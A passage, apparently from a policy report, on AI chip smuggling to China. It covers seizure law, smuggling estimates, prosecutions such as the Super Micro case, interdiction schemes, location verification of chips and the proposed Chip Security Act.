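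The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets the Commerce Department "inspect, search, detain, seize" controlled items, along with any ship, vehicle or aircraft that the department believes is carrying an illegal export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules let officers inspect and detain any item under US export law, and forbid a carrier to load it. To seize anything, officers need probable cause to believe that the law allows forfeiture.

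If nobody contests the seizure and the goods are worth no more than $500,000, the government can usually complete the forfeiture without a judge. Two servers with eight H100s each would exceed that limit, so most sizable chip cases go to court. There the government must show the goods were more likely than not involved in a violation, and an owner who knew nothing about it can get them back. After a criminal conviction, the U.S. Code also requires the exporter to forfeit the illegally exported item, the proceeds and any property used in the crime.

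Customs law offers the government an easier route. A 1917 statute covers illegal exports of "arms or munitions of war or other articles", a phrase broad enough to include servers. A 1960 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, authorizes the Attorney General to seize such goods and the vessels carrying them. Under the statute, once the government shows probable cause, the owner must prove that the export was lawful.

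### Ports, seas and airspace

The BIS rules allow inspections and seizures "inside or outside of the United States", but other countries do not have to accept that. An American agent who opened a crate in Penang without permission would violate Malaysia's sovereignty, so in practice the agent has to ask Malaysian customs to open it.

A state has full authority over goods being exported from its ports. It has the same authority over goods in transit, even inside a free trade zone, but needs a basis in its own law to seize them. Malaysia had one in October 2026, when customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

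A coastal state has less power over a foreign ship that is only passing by. Its territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it. The state should not normally board a passing ship over a crime that doesn't affect the state. In the next 12 miles, it can enforce its customs laws against ships that have broken them, or are about to break them, in its territory or territorial sea.

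Normally, only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it on the high seas. A foreign warship may board without that state's consent in a few cases, such as piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality. Even then, the right to board does not automatically include the right to seize the cargo.

States have much more control over aircraft than over ships, because a government can refuse a suspicious flight entry to its airspace or order it to land. This control matters because AI chips are valuable enough to send by air. In one American case, 27 servers with H100s cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Such a server weighs about 130 kilograms, so all 27 would weigh about 3.5 tonnes. A smuggler who can buy them can easily afford air freight and may never need to use a ship.

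### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the AI training compute China acquired that year.

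Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server makers, and divert part of them. They gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, a range based on reported cases, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of totals. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they consider those data unreliable.

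The situation changed quickly after CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. The paper expected a determined effort to yield thousands to tens of thousands a year.

The newest estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The report also compares its yearly figures with those of CNAS and an analyst at ChinaTalk:

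| Estimate | Chips | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range (H100 equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted that figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undiscovered smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the probable number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

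The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend heavily on press reports, some about the same chips. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions come from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, and the Megaspeed allegations are unproven. The detection rate is also mostly a guess. Partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

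Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a free zone without entering the export statistics, but a gap of $3.2 billion is hard to explain that way. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server.

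Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that American officials now think smugglers have moved more than 115,000 restricted chips. That figure is compatible with the other estimates if the officials are counting only chips they can document. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands much better than any exact number.

### What officials seized

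In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 A100s reached China in two shipments. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

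Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors announced the next month, led to the largest American seizure of smuggled AI chips so far. A Houston businessman and his company admitted to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. In a related scheme, workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and described the chips as generic computer parts. After federal officials detained some of the equipment, one defendant allegedly discussed a cover story to get it released.

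The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker and two other men with diverting its servers to China. A Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg identifies the company as OBON, of Bangkok, according to Engadget. It allegedly had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

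The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for the manufacturer's auditors, then reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance camera recorded men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. The announcement mentions no seized servers. One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, which is about a separate $300 million case.

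The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to tell whether any chips are missing. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI takes both figures from press reporting. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together that month.

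The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. American authorities have not announced any charges or seizure. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia, and the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If the count finds them all, about two-fifths of Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions would be wrong.

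Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over 130 B300 servers bound for China, according to Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. Singapore has brought 41 charges against a Chinese citizen whose companies bought 917 servers from a local supplier.

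Six US investigations have produced 17 defendants, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The public list of seizures is shorter and may be incomplete, because the 2018 act keeps most enforcement information confidential. In public cases, the government has been much better at identifying smugglers than at recovering chips. Epoch AI observes that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals, but by then the chips from those deals are gone.

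### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments already have a cooperative scheme for intercepting weapons of mass destruction, which grew out of a failed seizure at sea. In December 2002, at the United States' request, the Spanish navy boarded the So San, a North Korean-owned freighter that flew no flag. Under bags of cement the sailors found 15 Scud missiles, with warheads and fuel, which had been legally sold to Yemen. Dunne (2013) recounts in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, that there was no legal basis for keeping the missiles, and the ship went on to deliver its cargo.

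President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Eleven states wrote its Statement of Interdiction Principles, and 102 had endorsed it by 2013, including Russia and Singapore. China has not joined. Participants agree to stop transfers of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems and related materials to and from states and groups "of proliferation concern". They also agree to share information quickly and strengthen their own laws.

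The principles list six actions. Participants promise not to transport such cargo themselves, to search suspicious ships under their own flag, and to seriously consider letting other states board those ships. They also promise to search suspicious ships in their own waters, to inspect suspicious aircraft or deny them passage, and to inspect cargo at ports where it changes ships.

These promises are political commitments. Dunne, a former British customs official, emphasizes that endorsing them creates no new legal powers, so every search still needs a basis in existing national and international law. If the So San sailed today under a Cambodian flag, Spain would need Cambodia's permission to board, and could keep the missiles only if the shipment violated Cambodian law. Dunne also found that most PSI interdictions take place in port and that boarding a ship in international waters is one of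 the least likely scenarios. The scheme therefore depends more on customs officers than on navies.

To strengthen the scheme, the United States has signed boarding agreements with 11 states that register many of the world's ships. Liberia's agreement, for example, lets American officers board a suspect ship if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours. Like the scheme, these agreements cover only weapons of mass destruction and related goods.

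An H100 on its way to a commercial data center does not fit that description, but one on its way to a North Korean weapons laboratory probably would. The UN Security Council defines related materials to include goods on national control lists that could help someone design or make such weapons, and AI chips are on the American list and can run nuclear simulations. A shipment to Alibaba would not qualify, and the PSI's participants never agreed to treat ordinary trade with China as proliferation.

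### The argument for an interdiction scheme for chips

A similar scheme for AI chips would be justified if the chips were dangerous enough to warrant stopping trade, officials could find the shipments, enough states consented, and seizures changed what the buyers could do.

Supporters can argue that chip shipments are dangerous enough to intercept because large numbers of chips train models with military value, and that the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case was enough for a serious training cluster. But a single server is less dangerous than a Scud missile, and it provides only about 1 percent of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply. Washington has also weakened its case by licensing H200s for about ten Chinese buyers while asking a Florida court for 50 smuggled ones. The two policies are consistent, since a license can carry conditions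 that smugglers avoid, but Panama might reasonably ask why its ships should be stopped for taking a chip to China that the United States licenses for sale there. The premise that the cargo is dangerous holds for large shipments and for known military buyers.

If all 660,000 H100 equivalents had traveled in servers of eight H100s, they would have filled 82,500 servers weighing about 10,700 tonnes in total. Hong Kong's airport alone handles nearly 5 million tonnes of cargo a year, so random freight searches would find almost nothing, especially when the boxes are labeled "computer parts".

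Random checks on chips after sale work much better as a way to measure smuggling. CNAS gives a formula for the number of inspections needed:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on how many were exported, how many missing chips would count as large-scale smuggling, and the desired confidence. If 1 million chips were exported and 10,000 are missing, a random sample of about 229 is enough to detect the problem with 90 percent confidence, because inspectors need to find only one missing chip. To stop the smuggling, officials would have to find the other 9,999 before they left.

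Intercepting shipments depends on tips, and investigators get better tips from business records than from searching ports. The startup OBON, for example, would have needed about 100 megawatts of data center space for its servers, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed this. Nvidia replies that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a warning sign. That is sometimes true, but a supplier can ask to see the data center. Location verification, which provides technical evidence of where a chip is, could supply more tips.

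The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) works because nearly every state has accepted some duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. No treaty creates a similar duty for AI chips. China would refuse to consent to interceptions, and smugglers could send their cargo on Chinese ships and aircraft. Beijing could also copy the scheme to enforce its own reexport controls, by asking friendly ports to hold European arms makers' shipments.

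More encouragingly, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan have recently acted against suspected smugglers under their own laws, without an interdiction treaty. Their customs services may be more willing to hold a suspicious shipment for a few days than their governments are to endorse a public scheme aimed at China.

At least one draft treaty goes much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 to halt the development of superintelligence. Countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The parties could take "protective actions" against a state or group that was building superintelligence anyway, including seizing chips and, as a last resort, using military force. The draft assumes that the United States and China would lead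 the agreement together. If they did, interdiction would have the broad consent it lacks today, but its purpose would no longer be to keep American chips out of China.

**Effect.** Seizures hurt smugglers only if they happen often enough. Consider a smuggler who pays full price for servers, resells them in China at R times that price, and loses everything when officials seize a shipment. Ignoring other costs, the business breaks even when the share of shipments seized is

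q = 1 − 1/R

In two deals on Epoch AI's list, servers bought for $180 million resold for $230 million, and servers bought for about $50 million resold for $103 million. At those prices, smugglers would break even if 22 percent of shipments were seized in the first case and 51 percent in the second. The seizures described above come to less than $100 million, around 2 percent of the $4.2 billion of hardware in the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations. More seizures would also raise prices in China, making the shipments that got through more profitable.

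Prison may deter smugglers more than losing goods does, and prosecutors don't need to catch a shipment to bring charges. But chips that have reached China keep running after the smuggler is arrested. A well-timed seizure can achieve more than an arrest, especially when it reveals what a government already knows. In October 2003 the German owner of the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed them. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program two months later, but it had been negotiating since March, so people dispute how much the seizure contributed. A centrifuge program can also depend on a few specialized parts, whereas a Chinese AI developer that loses 50 servers can buy others or rent computing time abroad.

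The argument supports cooperation between customs services in the few places where most diverted servers change hands. Officials there could agree to hold a large shipment for a short, fixed period when another government presents evidence, and to release it if the buyer turns out to be legitimate. The case for a new power to board ships is not supported, because it would apply at sea, where smugglers have the least need to go, and each use could start a dispute with a flag state or with Beijing.

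### A pallet in Singapore

A pallet of B300 servers is waiting at Singapore's airport. The shipping papers name a data center in Johor, but American investigators have evidence that the buyer is in Shenzhen. They cannot seize the pallet themselves, and Singapore does not enforce unilateral American controls.

Singapore can still use its fraud law, as it did in 2025, and hold the servers as evidence. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, likewise described the Megaspeed investigation as a question of whether the company broke Singaporean law. But if the supplier knew the servers were going to Shenzhen and the shipping papers list that destination, there is no fraud, and Singapore may have no reason to stop the pallet unless it has listed B300 servers separately.

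Singapore could act against a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for North Korea under its own law and UN sanctions. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) would help countries cooperate, but it would not supply the legal power to act. An interdiction scheme for chips would need the same kind of legal basis, so adding B300 servers to Singapore's export control list would accomplish more than signing a statement of principles.

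### A ship under Panama's flag

If a Panama-registered container ship is due to carry 100 H100 servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen, Malaysia can search it before departure, and its permit rule for AI chips gives customs a reason to. Once the ship is passing another country's coast, that country has little basis for stopping it over a breach of American export law.

On the high seas, an American warship would need Panama's consent to board. The boarding agreement between the two countries does not cover the servers, so Panama would have to decide this case individually, and might well find that the ship had broken none of its laws. As with the So San, the Americans could find the cargo but have no right to keep it. The search might also fail, because sailors cannot easily reach a container in the middle of a stack at sea. Asking the shipping company to unload the container at another port, as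 in the BBC China case, would be safer, but a company with regular business in China may refuse.

### Weights on a network

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over 13 minutes. The data can cross several countries in encrypted pieces that look like any other traffic, and customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect. American rules allow the seizure of intangible property, but seizing one copy of a file doesn't disable the others. Officials would have to stop the transfer at the sender's computers, so preventing it depends on security inside the company that holds the weights.

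Model weights sometimes travel as cargo. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing data to train a model on rented chips, and planned to bring the results home. Customs officers could have taken the drives, but model weights are no longer on the American control list, so officers would need some other violation to justify keeping them. The engineers could also send another copy over the internet.

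## Verifying where chips are after sale

Megaspeed's lawyers are counting its chips to find out whether tens of thousands are missing. If every chip could respond to a signed query over the internet, most of that count would take minutes. But even a perfect count wouldn't show who was using the chips or what they were using them for.

### Where, who and what for

If 1,000 H100s are in the Johor data center listed on their export papers, a location check would find nothing wrong, even if a company from Shenzhen were renting all of them. That rental needs a license under the November 2026 rule, but only the operator's customer records would reveal it. Even those records would show nothing wrong if the renter were a Malaysian firm secretly training a model for the Chinese navy.

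Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sort methods that governments could introduce within about a year by which of these questions they answer, and rate how effective each would be:

| Method | Question | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing shipping papers | Where | Low | Smugglers forge them |
| Visits by inspectors | Where | High | Expensive, and operators can stage equipment |
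| Live video inspections | Where | Medium | AI can fake the video |
| Random requests to return a chip | Where | High | Officials need a registry of chips |
| Timing a chip's signed reply | Where | High | The chip must be running and online |
| Background checks on buyers | Who | Medium | They end at the sale |
| Audits of the computing power each cloud customer gets | What for | Medium | Auditors need confidential records |
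| Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | What for | Low | A plausible business can hide another use |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and export officials do not yet use either the timing method or return requests. Audits of cloud customers are better for identifying who is using the chips than for finding out why. A customer that uses 1,000 chips for six weeks is probably training a model, but the audit doesn't show what the model will do.

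### Timing a chip's reply

The timing method, called delay-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and keeps a record that lets others check the chip's signature.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
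4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer, and the signature stops another computer from answering in the chip's place. The distance follows from

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

where t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers per second in a vacuum, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometers if the signal traveled through fiber the whole way.

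Part of the 10 milliseconds goes into computing the signature. If that takes 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled for only 6, and the chip is within 900 kilometers. But the server can subtract only the shortest possible signing time, because a cheat might have found a way to sign faster than usual. Any other delay, such as a detour through a distant router, also makes the circle larger than necessary.

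A circle with a 1,500-kilometer radius around Singapore includes Johor, Jakarta and Bangkok. The nearest part of China, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away. One server in Singapore can therefore show that a chip in Johor is not in China, but showing that the chip is in Malaysia takes several servers, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Places near the Chinese border need faster replies. Hanoi is about 130 kilometers from China, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border, even if signals travel no faster than light does in fiber.

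*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another way to combine the measurements, which uses each landmark's past delays to estimate the most likely location. This should give a smaller area, but the estimate depends on typical network behavior, which a smuggler can alter.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS signals are easy to fake and often do not penetrate data center walls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the timing method, concludes that timing is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export control.

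### Trials

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to locate rented machines from network delays. They first timed signals between a machine in Sofia and 30 servers around the world. Each delay limited how far the machine could be from that server, which put it inside a circle on the map. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, which ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

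A denser network of 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public system of small measuring devices, did far better. It placed a B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 false locations. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 kilometers away through fiber. One probe had to be discarded because its impossibly fast reply showed that its registered position was wrong. An older V100 chip, farther from the nearest reliable probe, was placed within 270 kilometers of its declared site.

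The location estimates are accurate enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, but the probes timed the server's network connection, not a signature from the chip. A proxy computer in the right city could have answered for a chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay say they solve this problem by also identifying the chip from tiny differences in how long its processing units take to reach memory. But measuring a B200's full pattern takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a proxy to fetch it from another continent. Requiring the chip to produce a signature within the timed reply protects better against proxies.

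Researchers have also built a prototype that uses the chip's key. It ran on H100s and used rented Google servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary.

### How a smuggler could beat it

Slowing the reply, the simplest trick, does not help a smuggler much, because it enlarges the circle until the chip could be almost anywhere, and officials can treat that as a failed check. Speeding up the reply is more useful. If the verifier assumes that signals take the usual indirect route through the public internet, a direct private line can make a distant chip look close. A microwave link can even carry the reply faster than light travels through fiber, because radio waves move through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. No link can exceed that vacuum speed, so a careful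 verifier would use it to calculate distance wherever geography allows.

A smuggler who extracts a chip's key can use it on an ordinary computer in Johor to answer location checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a real danger when an adversary has physical access to the chip. They propose recognizing chips by physical quirks instead, and re-identified up to 100 percent of them in small tests. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the silicon itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. Each chip also has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to extract 10,000 keys. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this scale makes even an imperfect check a deterrent for large data centers.

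Unplugging a chip is much easier, and a chip that stops responding may simply have failed. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that staff at an American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 A100s and H100s each year because of faults. At that rate, about 45 chips would stop responding each year in an honest data center with 10,000. If 3,000 stopped responding in a week, someone should inspect the site.

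The method also cannot locate a chip until it goes online. Many of the servers in the Super Micro case, for example, may never have run at the address on the papers. A rule could require each chip to send its first reply within, say, 60 days of delivery. Such a rule could do little about the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have already moved, because the chips' owners would have to install the new firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

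Location verification would be inexpensive by the industry's standards. IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher total would buy about 44 H100 servers at the price smugglers have paid.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data such as power use, temperature, workload and errors, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its code so that customers can check what it collects.

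The service also checks whether a chip is genuine. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia compares the measurements with expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. The agent works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but the signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100s and H200s in the smuggling cases are Hopper chips, so Fleet Intelligence can list them but not verify their signatures.

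A signed pass proves that the chip is real and its firmware is intact, but not where the chip is. Nvidia's introduction says that customers can group their servers by physical location, but it describes no method of timing replies. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has separately confirmed it is developing such a method, which uses delays to Nvidia's own servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. How well Nvidia can locate a chip whose owner is lying about where it is depends on that method.

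The service has other limits. As 3DTested points out, it only monitors chips, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off those that turned up in China. It does not identify the people renting a server. Workload data might hint at what the chips are doing, since thousands of chips running near full power for weeks are probably training something. A smuggler can also decline to install the agent unless the supplier makes installation a condition of sale. Nvidia promised on November 30, 2026 to do this for some foreign cloud companies. At that point the service covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

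### Sending someone to look

An inspector can find a chip that is switched off or still in its box, and can see whether a supposed data center is an empty warehouse. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few inspectors. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* (2025) says one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and inspections had historically reached less than 1 percent of goods. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave it short.

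Inspections that do take place can still fail. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm while the inspector looked at dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking everyone's credentials beforehand, looking for tampered labels and making sure the machines run. To be certain, the inspector can have a running chip produce its signature, which a dummy cannot do even with a genuine sticker.

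Suppliers can also inspect sites. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had inspected a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and suspended shipments after it was not allowed to open certain boxes, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. The boxes may have held lawful chips, but a supplier, unlike a prosecutor, can act on a refusal without finding out what was inside.

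Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS license private auditors, who could inspect far more sites than its own staff. No such system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, the system would need some protection against auditors going easy on exporters who give them a lot of business.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. By the CNAS formula, a few hundred requests would probably be enough to reveal large-scale smuggling. But some smugglers could meet the deadline, because a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours and post the chip from there. The requests would catch smugglers who had resold their chips or lost track of them, but not those who could still get one back quickly.

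### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass. The latest full text is the June 28 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) from Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House.

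Under that text, Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. Data center chips sent abroad would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country under an American arms embargo or any other country Commerce names. A move from Malaysia to Indonesia would not count, so Commerce would only need to rule out the forbidden countries, which is what the timing method does best.

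Under the act, the mechanism could be software, periodic inspections, or regular statements from an American company that it has kept continuous control of the chips. The last two options make sense for an American cloud company with its own guards and technicians, and for data centers that stay off the internet for security reasons. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but the act would not require anyone to check what the chips are computing.

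The bill has become more flexible over time. The original version gave Commerce 180 days. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 required "location verification" technology and imposed a duty to notify the government of problems. In the June 2026 text, Commerce decides whether to include a reporting duty. It may also waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness against foreign chips, harm national security interests and leave a problem that other export powers cannot solve. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

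### The defense bill

The Chip Security Act has its best chance of passing as part of the annual defense bill. In July 2026, a report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said that the Senate's version would include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The version the House passed had nothing comparable, as Kasanmascheff notes, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the three measures.

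They did, in early December. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little. Both houses still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it. At this same stage in 2025, the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

The three bills depend on one another to some extent. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would probably raise the price smugglers can charge there, making it more important to detect diversion. The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to replace the missing chips with its own.

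### Industry's objections

**Feasibility.** In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the act, who said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. Foster has an interest in the bill, has nothing in writing and got no confirmation from Nvidia. The H100 prototype is better evidence that the requirements are workable, as is a report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* that Google tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. The association's objection is still partly valid for older chips and for fleets of millions, where nobody has tested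 the method against people determined to evade it.

Nvidia also argued in October that there is little diversion to detect, calling it insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

**Privacy.** Critics compare tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan to give the government access to encrypted calls. The comparison doesn't fit the timing method, which reveals a chip's identity and rough distance but nothing about the customer's data. It fits Fleet Intelligence slightly better, since a competitor could learn from its power and workload records when a company is training a large model. Commerce's proposed record of every chip's user would also be sensitive. A timed reply alone would protect privacy better than the tool Nvidia has chosen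 to promote.

Nvidia says its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, responds that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That overstates the text, which only says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch. The same clause doesn't change Commerce's other powers. The act is fairly harmless on this point, though, since a chip can sign a random number for a location check without accepting any commands. New firmware can contain new flaws, but data centers already install updates regularly.

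Location tracking could reduce foreign sales, because buyers may distrust a chip that reports to Americans, whatever its firmware does. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in July 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia has few sales left to lose in China, where it now tells investors to expect no revenue, but a government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could have the same worry.

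Supporters reply that verification could increase sales to such countries, because Washington would have less reason to fear diversion. Under the June text, Commerce is asked to consider looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms but is not required to adopt any. A Malaysian data center operator would be more likely to accept the checks if they came with an exemption from the license it has needed since November.

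## Rights to recall or disable goods already sold

A location check can show that a chip has moved to Shenzhen, but it cannot bring the chip back or stop it from running. The supplier or its government needs some power over the goods after they are sold to do that. American nuclear agreements have reserved such a power since the 1970s, and some researchers want to build one into AI chips.

### Five powers over delivered goods

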